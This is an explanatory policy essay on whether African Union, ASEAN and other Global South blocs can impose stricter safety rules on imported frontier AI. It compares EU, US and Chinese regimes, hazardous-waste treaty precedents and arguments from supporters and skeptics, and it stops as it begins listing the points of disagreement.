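# Whether Global South regional blocs can set stricter norms for frontier AI

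## Frontier AI, regional blocs and what it means to import a model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text, build software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did one job each. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Most other countries import them, meaning that their people, firms and ministries use models designed, trained and tested abroad. A group of importing countries may want stricter safety rules for these models than the producing countries have. Whether the group can make those rules effective depends partly on law and partly on markets. African states set a precedent in another trade in 1991, when they adopted the Bamako Convention, a treaty that bans imports of hazardous waste that the global treaty allowed.

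### Who makes frontier AI

The American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord with the White House in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Cost explains much of the concentration. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, and reports that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. The paper's "Global Majority" is roughly what others call the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Many people there cannot yet use a frontier model. In the paper's figures, only 37% of Africans were online,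 compared with 67% of people worldwide.

### Three ways a model arrives

The European Union's AI law treats a model as "placed on the market" however it is supplied. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the law lists cloud services, downloads, integration into applications, and APIs, which let one program send requests to another. For an importing state, these fall into three cases, each of which leaves regulators with different things they can control.

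A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet, and the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, never leave the server. The developer can change the model overnight or switch it off, and the developer's government can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. The company called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The US government did not need the consent of any importing state to impose or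 lift the controls.

A model can also enter a country inside another company's product, such as a bank's help desk or an office program, and the customer may not know which model it uses. The importing country's regulator can then often regulate a local firm, but that firm did not train the model and may know little about its weaknesses. EU law addresses this by requiring developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models.

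An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Once a copy is on a machine in Dakar or Jakarta, its developer cannot withdraw it or fix a dangerous flaw in it, and an order like the one in June would have had no effect on it. Users can retrain it, and EU rules treat the person who modifies a model as its new provider only when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

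### What a regional bloc can adopt

A regional bloc is a standing organisation of neighbouring states that can agree common positions, strategies or treaties. The African Union, with 55 members, is the largest in the Global South; ASEAN plays a similar role in Southeast Asia. The documents these blocs adopt vary widely in legal force, which their titles do not reliably indicate.

A declaration sets out shared principles. It creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores it risks embarrassment. A strategy or policy framework gives more detail about what governments should do and by when, but it is no more binding. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is an example. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding instrument later. A model law is a draft statute for member states to copy. It takes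 effect only in countries whose parliaments enact it, with whatever changes they make.

A treaty binds only the states that have ratified or acceded to it, so even the African Union's strongest instrument can leave some of its members unbound. Signing alone does not make a state a party, and a treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of ratifications. The Bamako Convention is a treaty, as is the African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection, which Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, reads alongside the AI strategy as part of one continental framework.

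The EU is also a regional bloc, but comparisons with it are risky because its regulations apply in every member state without national ratification. When it adopted its AI Act in 2024, it legislated for all 27 members at once. Neither the African Union nor ASEAN makes AI law this way, but both can agree on a shared position to take into wider talks. The African Union calls this a Common African Position, and Spiniello sees the main promise of the AI strategy in coordinating positions before international negotiations reach their final stages.

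### Three senses of setting a norm

People who argue about whether a bloc can "set a norm" for AI often mean different things by it. At least three need separate names:

1. *Binding members.* The rule obliges the bloc's own states, so that a government that ignores it breaks a legal commitment.
2. *Changing companies.* Foreign developers alter what they test, disclose or release because of the rule. They may do so only for users in the bloc, or for everyone.
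3. *Spreading the rule.* Governments outside the bloc, or the drafters of a global treaty, take the rule over as their own.

Each of these can happen without the others. A treaty can bind its parties without changing what any company does, if the parties never enforce it. A company can change its product worldwide to suit one large market while no other government legislates. Governments can formally adopt a rule from states that never managed to apply it at home. Evidence for one sense is therefore weak evidence for the others, which is especially important here because the precedent is a waste treaty and the target is software.

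### The Brussels effect

The best-developed theory of how a regional rule changes companies and spreads abroad is the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the EU's influence. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU exports its standards without using international institutions or seeking other nations' cooperation. Companies follow EU rules to get access to its market, then often find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. Bradford calls this worldwide change in companies the *de facto* effect. The rule can also spread when foreign governments copy EU law, which Bradford calls the *de jure* effect.

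Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

- *Market size.* The consumer market is so large, and uniform enough, that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- *Regulatory capacity.* Institutions exist that can write and enforce detailed rules. Bradford stresses that governments have to choose to build these; a big market does not supply them.
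- *Strict rules.* Politicians want demanding standards. The United States has had the market and the capacity, but since the 1990s mostly not the will.
- *A target that cannot easily move away.* Capital can go elsewhere when regulation becomes a burden, whereas consumers stay where they are.
- *Products that are costly to split by region.* If a company can cheaply sell a compliant version in one place and a looser version elsewhere, the rule stops at the border.

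Bradford says the last condition is the most important in the theory because it explains why companies apply some rules worldwide and others only locally. A company may keep a single standard for technical or legal reasons, or to preserve economies of scale. It may also want to protect its reputation by not having to tell some customers that it protects them less than it protects Europeans. In 2021 Bradford thought that only the EU met all five conditions, and that China would take a long time to do so because regulatory capacity depends more on income per person than on the total size of the economy.

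Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory's conditions to the draft AI Act and concluded that companies and foreign governments were both likely to follow parts of it. They argued that companies are less likely to sell separate versions when compliance requires early forking, a basic change early in development, because they would then have to maintain two parallel systems. If the change is late and shallow, selling two versions is cheap. They expected the strongest effect from requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, and a weaker one on products whose markets are already regional, such as credit scoring. These were forecasts based on a draft that did not yet include specific duties for general-purpose models.

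The June 2026 shutdown also bears slightly on the splitting condition. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well, so it was evidently not ready to separate users by nationality at short notice. Separating users by country is much more routine, because a company can decline to offer a service in a given place, so the episode is weak evidence that hosted models are hard to split by region.

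### What a stricter rule has to exceed

A stricter norm is one that demands more than the law of the producing state or the prevailing global rule. Regional rules on hazardous waste could be compared with a global treaty, but no global treaty sets safety duties for frontier models. Regional AI norms therefore have to be compared with the main existing regimes, which differ considerably in strictness.

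The EU's rules are the most demanding in force. Its AI Act normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

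These duties began on 2 August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so there is almost no record yet of how it will use fines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, as CADE reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to the National Law Review, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

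California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks and report critical incidents. They must disclose whether they used an outside auditor, but they don't have to use one. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, no US state law covers as many models, or as many kinds of risk and harm, as the EU's rules do. New York has a law much like California's, and Illinois has approved one that requires outside evaluation.

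A bloc that copied the EU's rules would already be stricter than California. To be stricter than the EU, it would need a requirement that is not in the text of the AI Act, such as compulsory testing by outsiders or a licence before release.

China's binding AI rules apply mostly within China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) describes interim measures on generative AI services and later measures on labelling synthetic content, which together introduce safety assessments and content labels. The interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply when a firm in Nairobi downloads a Chinese open-weight model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its second version, covers the loss of human control over AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

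The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House settled the details of this testing in August but had still not published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The September accord added commitments on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

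Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it as drafted, American law would be stricter than the EU's on testing and release, and an importing bloc would have much less room to set a stricter rule.

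## The case that importing regions can set stricter rules

An importing bloc currently has room to ask more of frontier AI developers than American law does, and on some points more than the EU does. Several writers, many of them African, think blocs in the Global South can use this room, but few call for binding import rules on frontier models. Most make the smaller claim that such blocs can influence what companies and global negotiators decide.

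Spiniello starts from the three centres of digital power that Bradford describes in a later book, *Digital Empires*: an American model led by private enterprise, a Chinese one that combines state direction with industrial capacity, and a European one that relies mostly on regulation. Spiniello accepts this as an account of how rules spread, and notes that procurement decisions, technical standards and the cost of switching suppliers matter as well as market access. But the account is a poor guide to where priorities begin, because it treats every country outside the three centres mainly as a recipient. Okolo and Raji give an example of a priority that began elsewhere. The African Union's AI strategy counts environmental damage and threats to African values among its four main kinds of risk, whereas the EU's AI Act grades uses of AI by how dangerous they are.

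Spiniello asks how the African Union can exercise "normative influence" when almost any state may join the talks but a few still control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 to widen that discussion. Spiniello doesn't conclude that the African Union is a fourth empire. This kind of influence is norm-setting in the sense of spreading a rule, and it doesn't require the African Union to bind any company.

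A more ambitious version of the argument holds that a region can also bind its own members and change what companies do there. It rests on four premises: states may decide what enters their territory; a bloc pools its members' markets, votes and expertise; importers in other fields have adopted stricter rules than exporters; and such rules can spread.

### Why an importer might want more

The case also depends on importing states having a reason to want stricter rules than the producers do. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest set of reasons in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. They used "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks, and expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that the same system would do more damage in countries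 with weak state institutions, economies built on cheap labour for export, frequent armed conflict and high public trust in technology.

They describe six risks. Companies in rich countries could automate the telemarketing and IT work they now send abroad, and bring it home. Cheap autonomous weapons could make wars deadlier in the regions where war is already most common. Governments with a history of repression could use AI agents to watch dissenters around the clock, in places where courts and data protection laws offer little defence. People could be easier to manipulate, since surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries. Western assumptions built into the models could further marginalise local cultures. Systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend could cause mass death.

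The first five risks support a stricter local rule fairly directly, because the harm is larger in the importing country than in the producing one. The sixth would harm everyone, so it is mainly a reason for strict rules in Washington and Beijing. But the paper adds that mass deaths in the Global South would be especially unjust if the technology had mostly benefited the North. A population that bears the risk and gets little of the benefit has good reason to accept less risk than the producers would.

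Other writers point to problems that producing states have little reason to regulate. The London think tank Chatham House warned that AI tools may often ignore African values and reflect those of the leading AI countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists electronic waste as a risk.

### A state may decide what enters its territory

Most of these authors take this premise for granted, but *TWAILing AI Governance* (Mudeyi and Effoduh, 2025) grounds it in colonial history. TWAIL, or Third World Approaches to International Law, is a school of scholars who hold that international law has tended to preserve colonial hierarchies. Mudeyi and Effoduh argue that colonial powers took raw materials out of Africa and left behind legal codes written elsewhere, and that technology companies now collect data from African users to improve their models under rules, such as the EU's AI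 Act, that African states had little part in drafting. Former colonies asserted control over their natural resources after independence, and Mudeyi and Effoduh want them to do the same with digital resources. They call the African Union's strategy "an act of defiance against digital coloniality".

They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, African states to develop AI together, and lawyers to stop treating technology as neutral. They also want a UN treaty that shares out authority over AI governance. None of these demands covers how a developer tests or releases a frontier model. The argument therefore supplies a right and a motive to regulate, but it does not establish how strict a safety rule should be.

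Many African states have signed bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors. Mudeyi and Effoduh also say these treaties prevent governments from passing laws that would cut investors' profits. That is too strong as a general statement, because a treaty usually leaves the law in place and lets the investor claim compensation. The threat of a large claim can still deter a poor government from passing the law.

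Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, also listed several ways, beyond controlling imports, in which a Global South country's own laws could affect the most dangerous systems. The country might host a supercomputer or cloud data centre where a company trains them. It might supply the workers who rate a model's answers during training. Or local developers might fine-tune a powerful open-weight model, training it further for a new purpose.

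For the last case, they proposed that anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced models would have to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. If the result was about as capable as the leading models, the developer would have to build in monitoring and control its release. If the assessment found severe risk or a lot of uncertainty, the developer would need approval first. This would be stricter than EU law in one respect, because the EU's threshold for modified models is based on computing power, while this proposal depends on what the modified model can do. Fine-tuning has become cheap, so a capability test would catch many cases that fall below the EU's threshold.

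These rules would apply to a state's own residents, so they support norm-setting in the sense of binding a bloc's members. The authors concede that the rules need a well-resourced regulator, which most Global South countries have lacked. They think India and Singapore could enforce them, and point to how those countries monitor tax compliance.

For hosted models, the same premise is much weaker. Abungu and colleagues (2024) conclude that domestic measures "may have limited usefulness" because users can get around a block with a virtual private network, and even China's firewall doesn't stop everyone. Governments could try to slow down the computing that runs the models, but they would struggle to find the right data centres, which may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national and regional policies specific to highly capable AI, and coalitions to press AI companies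 and Western governments while the technology is still in development. They put more faith in pressure on producers than in border controls.

### A bloc pools markets, votes and expertise

Of the three kinds of pooling, a pooled market is the one that might make companies change their products. The researcher Arthur Gwagwa, whose views appear in Utrecht University's *A manifesto for African digital sovereignty*, attributes Africa's weak position in global AI rulemaking partly to its small market power and partly to political fragmentation. A common rule can reduce the fragmentation, but it does not raise incomes, which also affect the market's value.

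Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that regional AI rules create larger, more predictable markets and lower the cost of compliance. That gives a bloc bargaining power, because a company that would otherwise face dozens of national laws might accept one stricter rule in their place. Tomar, however, hopes regional governance will focus on creating markets and "less on constraints". A bloc could just as easily adopt a single lighter rule.

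Votes matter in global negotiations, and supporters have more historical examples for this argument than for their others. African states hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. In their 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues gave several cases in which coalitions of poorer countries changed global rules. The Non-Aligned Movement pressed for a fairer balance between nuclear and non-nuclear states at review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. With wide support from other developing countries, India argued at the 2015 Paris climate talks that rich countries should carry heavier duties, and the final agreement says they should take the lead in cutting emissions.

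Their most useful example is access to medicines. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property obliged members to protect patents for at least 20 years, even as HIV was devastating countries such as South Africa. In June 2001 the African Group and its allies asked for a special discussion of patents and access to medicines. That November, the WTO's members declared that governments could license other firms to make patented drugs without the owner's consent, and could decide for themselves what justified it. A further decision in August 2003 let countries without drug factories import the cheaper copies.

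A few rich countries controlled these drugs, as they do frontier AI, and the change took some exclusive rights away from powerful companies. But the African Group wanted more access to a product, and a safety rule may reduce access. In Paris, India was also seeking lighter duties for developing countries. Both cases are good evidence that a coalition can win relief for its members, but weaker evidence that it can make foreign companies accept stricter safety checks.

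The authors recognize the danger that governments could use their votes to weaken international rules and speed up the technology if they come to regard highly capable AI as essential to their development. A report by Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria has already urged African countries to concentrate on adopting AI, reasoning that even a fraction of the growth forecast for the United States and China would sharply reduce poverty.

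Expertise is the scarcest of the three. Nwonye (2026), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in Practice*, offers the most concrete plan for sharing it and the clearest proposal for a binding regional rule. ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, would require an "AI Harm Passport" for any system used in sensitive areas such as lending, hiring, health advice and border control. The document would name the developer, the institution using the system and a responsible official, show how the system performed for local people and languages, and explain how someone could appeal. Institutions would report serious failures to a national registry, and regulators would warn each other, so that Ghana would not have to rediscover a fault Nigeria had already found.

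Nwonye would apply the passport's local testing requirement first to Nigerian public services, then to banks and other private firms, and then have ECOWAS turn it into a protocol, model law or standard. The evidence for local testing comes from failures elsewhere. In one American study, five speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Nwonye presents such cases as warnings because they contain no West African data. Neither the EU's duties for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 requires tests in Hausa or Wolof, so the passport would be stricter than both on this point.

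The plan, though, regulates uses of AI, not the models themselves. It would cover a frontier model inside a Lagos bank's loan system but probably not the same model opened in a browser, because no local institution has deployed it there. It binds members, and it could affect companies indirectly if local customers start asking developers for evidence. Nwonye admits that regulators short of money and technical staff could reduce it to paperwork, and also lists corruption, cost and capture by vendors as risks.

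### Importers have made stricter rules before

The Organization of African Unity's *Bamako Convention* (1991) is the clearest precedent. It bans imports of hazardous and radioactive waste, and also of products that have been withdrawn or refused registration for health or environmental reasons. The product ban may suit AI better than the waste ban. A regional rule that barred models withdrawn on safety grounds in their home country would let a bloc act without testing anything itself, though it would depend on others finding the danger first.

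A second precedent is the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a global treaty that lets a country refuse shipments of living genetically modified organisms even when the science on their risks is uncertain. Frontier AI is more like these organisms than like waste, because people disagree about how dangerous it is and many importers want it.

Both precedents show that importing states can bind themselves to tighter rules than exporters would like. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024, and it contains no duties aimed at general-purpose models. A regional treaty with even a single duty to test frontier models would go further, though it would still be less demanding than the EU's AI Act. National laws often contain no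 rules aimed at general-purpose models either. The same study found none in South Africa, whose government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

### How a regional rule might spread

Supporters look to diplomacy and imitation to spread African rules, and don't expect an African Brussels effect. The waste trade offers some encouragement. Four years after the Bamako Convention, the parties to the global Basel Convention adopted a ban on waste exports from richer to poorer countries, though the timing doesn't prove that Bamako led to the ban.

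*How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, by Musoni and Mabika for the European development policy think tank ECDPM, proposes that the African Union and the EU write a joint framework that could become a global reference. The framework would combine the EU's regulatory experience with the African strategy and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It would require risk assessments for systems such as biometric identification, support locally built models and strengthen African regulators. Though Musoni and Mabika don't put it this way, the partnership would give African priorities the backing of the large, rich market that Bradford's theory requires.

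It would also tie the rule's strictness to what Europe will accept. Musoni and Mabika themselves say that the EU's move to postpone parts of its AI Act raised doubts about the law as a model. They found that the declaration from the November 2025 EU–African Union summit was weak and did not mention the African Union's main AI and data frameworks. They do report one success, in which South Africa and the African Union got *ubuntu*, an African principle often translated as "I am because we are", into the G20 leaders' declaration. But *ubuntu* is a shared value and places no duty on any company.

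Their account of data protection is less encouraging, because European companies in Africa have put compliance with the EU's privacy law ahead of the laws of the countries where they operate. This strong regional rule did spread abroad, but it displaced local rules. An African AI rule would face the same problem wherever it differed from Europe's.

Some AI safety advocates who advise governments in the Global South see an easier route through national policy. Public consultations there can draw very few submissions, and ministries often adapt international templates, so one well-argued text can change a national policy. Such policies would also serve as a fallback if the EU or the United States weakened its own rules. Because ministries adapt templates, a bloc's strict model law could also spread quickly to many member states, but each government would still have to find the staff to enforce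 it.

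## The case that they lack the power or should aim at something else

Some people who doubt the case for stricter regional rules think a bloc such as the African Union has too little hold over foreign AI companies to change what they do. Others think strict rules would slow development in countries that couldn't enforce them. A few want strict AI rules but think rules aimed at frontier models would miss most of the harm AI does in Africa. Most of these skeptics still want African countries to regulate AI more than they do now.

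### Rules without leverage

Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, argues that African governments already regulate much of the AI used on the continent, contrary to the common view that they lag. They do so through data protection laws, limits on automated decisions and public purchasing rules, some of which are more explicit about automated decisions than American law. But Sidney worries about "governance without power", meaning rules that companies can ignore without serious consequences. Governments usually get power over AI companies from access to their markets, the volume of their purchases, control over infrastructure and data, and enforcement through audits and penalties.

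Africa is weak on most of these. In *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. When a hosted model goes wrong, an African regulator will often have no local server to inspect.

An African bloc would also fail several of Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect. It would meet the condition that consumers can't easily move away, but they spend too little to make the market indispensable. Most of its regulators are understaffed, and developers can usually restrict a hosted model in one region without changing it elsewhere. A company that disliked the bloc's rule could ignore it or leave at little cost. Some researchers doubt that even the EU can export its AI rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread, but Brookings' *The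 EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

India had trouble keeping a strict AI rule even though it has a huge market, about as many people as Africa and, unlike a regional bloc, a single national government. Its technology ministry told companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement after the industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025).

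Brazil had more success in 2024, when its data protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilian users' social media data. The authority lifted the ban after Meta agreed to add opt-outs and safeguards for children. But Brazil already had a data protection law in force and an agency to apply it, and Meta had a large Brazilian business to protect. The African Union has no regulator of its own, and frontier developers probably have much less to lose in its member states.

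Companies can also work around a weak regulator. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes research that found several breaches of Kenya's data protection law by Worldcoin, a biometric identity project, and difficulty enforcing the rules on deleting data.

Pooling countries into a bloc doesn't remove these weaknesses, and it adds the problem of getting members to agree. Cai and Guan cite an index of how ready governments are to use AI, which ranks Singapore 7th in the world and Cambodia 118th. Both belong to ASEAN, and Cai and Guan expect that any uniform binding rule there "would likely fracture at its weakest member state". The African Union has five times as many members, with wide gaps in electricity, internet access and public money. Collective action also takes time and staff, which the countries that need it most are least able to provide.

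Cai and Guan agree with supporters that poorer countries' votes give them a voice at the UN, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind anyone. Much of the technical work happens in standards bodies such as ISO, or through export controls, where these countries have far less influence. Cai and Guan don't expect the Global South to become a "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, a list that doesn't include frontier safety.

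Sidney thinks African governments can build the leverage they lack. They could agree on common requirements for the AI they buy, write them into contracts, and bargain with suppliers together. This would give a bloc some power over companies that want government business but, like Nwonye's passport, it would not cover models that people use directly.

### Development first

Even a bloc with enough power might be wrong to use it for strict rules. According to the Tony Blair Institute, countries that make technology and countries that adopt it have "fundamentally different interests" in how to regulate AI. Rules written in rich countries often put consumer protection first and can slow growth, which many poorer governments need more urgently. Stricter versions of those rules could slow growth further.

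Cai and Guan offer the most detailed account of what governments in the Global South want from AI governance. They sort countries by capability, which covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and by orientation, which is what a government mainly wants to achieve. They judge orientation from strategies, draft laws, budgets and international partnerships. The combination gives four types:

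| Type | Main examples | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members, including Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana and Senegal | Use AI for farming, health, education and public services, and treat its governance as part of development policy |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, with Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia at its core | Agree on voluntary regional guidelines that leave members room between American, European and Chinese rules |
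| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and South Africa on some issues | Build national computing capacity and promote their own approach to governance |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies |

On this account, neither the African Union nor ASEAN is well suited to strict binding rules. Cai and Guan warn that development-first countries may leave local firms less room to innovate if they adopt EU-style compliance rules too early. They add that these countries do consider risk, but tend to put crop warnings, public health, access to education and digital identity ahead of catastrophic risks from frontier models.

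The typology describes current policy better than it predicts what governments would accept. Cai and Guan say that countries can change type, and some of their placements look like matters of judgement. For instance, they describe the external-embedding group as weak in capability but include Uruguay, which ranks 55th for government readiness, ahead of Kenya at 68th. They also class Egypt as sovereignty-shaping, so the African Union's members don't all share the same priorities.

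The case against copying European rules is better documented. In *AI regulation in Africa*, Yilma and Mutung'u (2026) point out that the AI bills in Kenya and Ethiopia follow the EU's approach, which bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others according to their risk. They don't think the approach is bad in itself, but it was designed for places with well-funded regulators, mature digital markets and consumers who know their rights. Many African countries have passed data protection laws without creating a body to enforce them, or have underfunded the one they created. Yilma and Mutung'u expect the same to happen with AI laws.

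Paul Kimumwe of CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, found that most African AI strategies contain no budget. Kenya estimated that its strategy would cost 152 billion shillings over five years, but its 2026/27 budget has no dedicated funding for it. That budget gives the whole information technology sector 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online.

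Kimumwe also compares regional treaties with national laws. The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection, known as the Malabo Convention, took almost nine years to enter into force. Only 16 countries have ratified it, whereas 40 have passed national data protection laws. Governments were evidently willing to legislate on data protection, but many either didn't want to do so through the regional treaty or didn't get round to ratifying it.

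ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, gives examples of weak enforcement in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026). Kenya's data protection authority reported that it lacked 76% of the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 permits for sending personal data abroad in 2022 and fined no one. Copying Europe also didn't get African countries free movement of data with the EU. The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill, but by January 2026 it hadn't recognised any country in sub-Saharan Africa as giving data adequate protection.

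Weak regulators would be an even bigger problem for frontier AI, because few governments have people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities. A ban on withdrawn products, like the one in the Bamako Convention, would avoid this problem only where the producing country had already acted.

ITIF's evidence on costs is less convincing for this question. ITIF cites research that the EU's privacy law cut European firms' profits by 8.1% on average, with small businesses hit hardest, and reports that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. But the EU's law only took effect in 2018, so the South African figure can't measure the cost of copying it. Data protection laws also apply to almost every business, whereas safety duties for the most capable models would fall on a handful of foreign developers. Those duties would harm Africans mainly through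 higher prices or developers not offering the models at all, which could still be serious. Rwanda and Ethiopia already use AI to help screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, though such tools don't necessarily depend on frontier models.

ITIF also argues that poorer countries naturally adopt looser rules than richer ones. The Bamako Convention is an exception, but African countries gave up little by refusing imported hazardous waste. They would give up more by refusing a useful AI model, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the precedent applies to AI.

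Not all of these writers conclude that Africa should regulate lightly. Yilma and Mutung'u want African countries to write AI laws based on local problems, and to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in areas such as healthcare until they have done so. A moratorium would be stricter than the EU's AI Act, which allows most high-risk uses under conditions. It might also be easier to enforce, at least in public hospitals, because a health ministry can stop using a system without auditing it. Kimumwe wants laws specific to AI and properly funded regulators. The Tony Blair Institute warns that doing nothing is not a neutral choice, and even ITIF supports regional cooperation if it stays flexible.

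### Harms that model tests miss

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system, and on whom. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out informal workers, an automated welfare system may give people no way to appeal, or a medical translation model may fail in a language that nobody tested. Orembo cites a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which described machines mistranslating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

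A model can pass every frontier safety test and still be dangerous in use. The model may be the same in Nairobi and London, but the language, the clinic and the patient's chances of getting a mistake corrected differ. Developers and safety institutes seldom test in the relevant languages, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of failure.

Orembo also argues that common safety rules depend on institutions that many countries lack. Requiring a company to publish a risk report helps because journalists, courts and regulators may act on it. Where they are weak, disclosure may change very little. This is a problem for any bloc that copies the EU's or California's rules on frontier models, because both rely heavily on documentation and reporting. Adding more of the same duties would make the law stricter on paper without protecting people much better.

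Focusing on frontier models also takes up scarce staff. A government with a handful of AI specialists may prevent more harm by checking its own welfare system than by studying whether a foreign model could help a terrorist.

Orembo nonetheless calls the frontier risks legitimate, and her proposal suggests how a bloc could deal with both. She wants a regional safety institute, working through the African Union, because most of the continent's countries can't afford their own. It would pool experts, test imported systems in African languages and conditions, and draw on civil society groups, which often notice harm first. The Tony Blair Institute similarly lists abilities governments need for many kinds of AI risk, including investigating incidents, disabling faulty systems and holding someone responsible.

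Suppose a bloc required developers to give such an institute access to a frontier model before hospitals, banks and public bodies could use it. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and suspend the model if the institute found a grave fault. The institute could test the model's medical advice in Amharic and, with the right specialists, its ability to help with cyberattacks. Developers would report both kinds of incident to the same office. The two risks also overlap, since a cyberattack does more damage to a hospital with no backup system. Abungu and colleagues similarly argued that highly capable AI would do more harm where institutions are weak.

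This answers only part of the objection. Many of Orembo's examples need not involve a frontier model. A digital identity scheme or a credit score can run on fairly simple software, so a rule triggered by a model's capability would miss it. Covering these systems would require a rule on uses, like the harm passport that Nwonye proposed for West Africa. One institute could apply both rules, which answers the objection better than stretching one rule to cover everything. The institute would still need developers to give it access to their models. Existing safety institutes get access to unreleased models mostly through voluntary agreements, and an African one would have less to offer in return.

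### Where the views part

Both sides accept that African countries depend on AI made elsewhere and have had little say in its rules. They disagree on six points:

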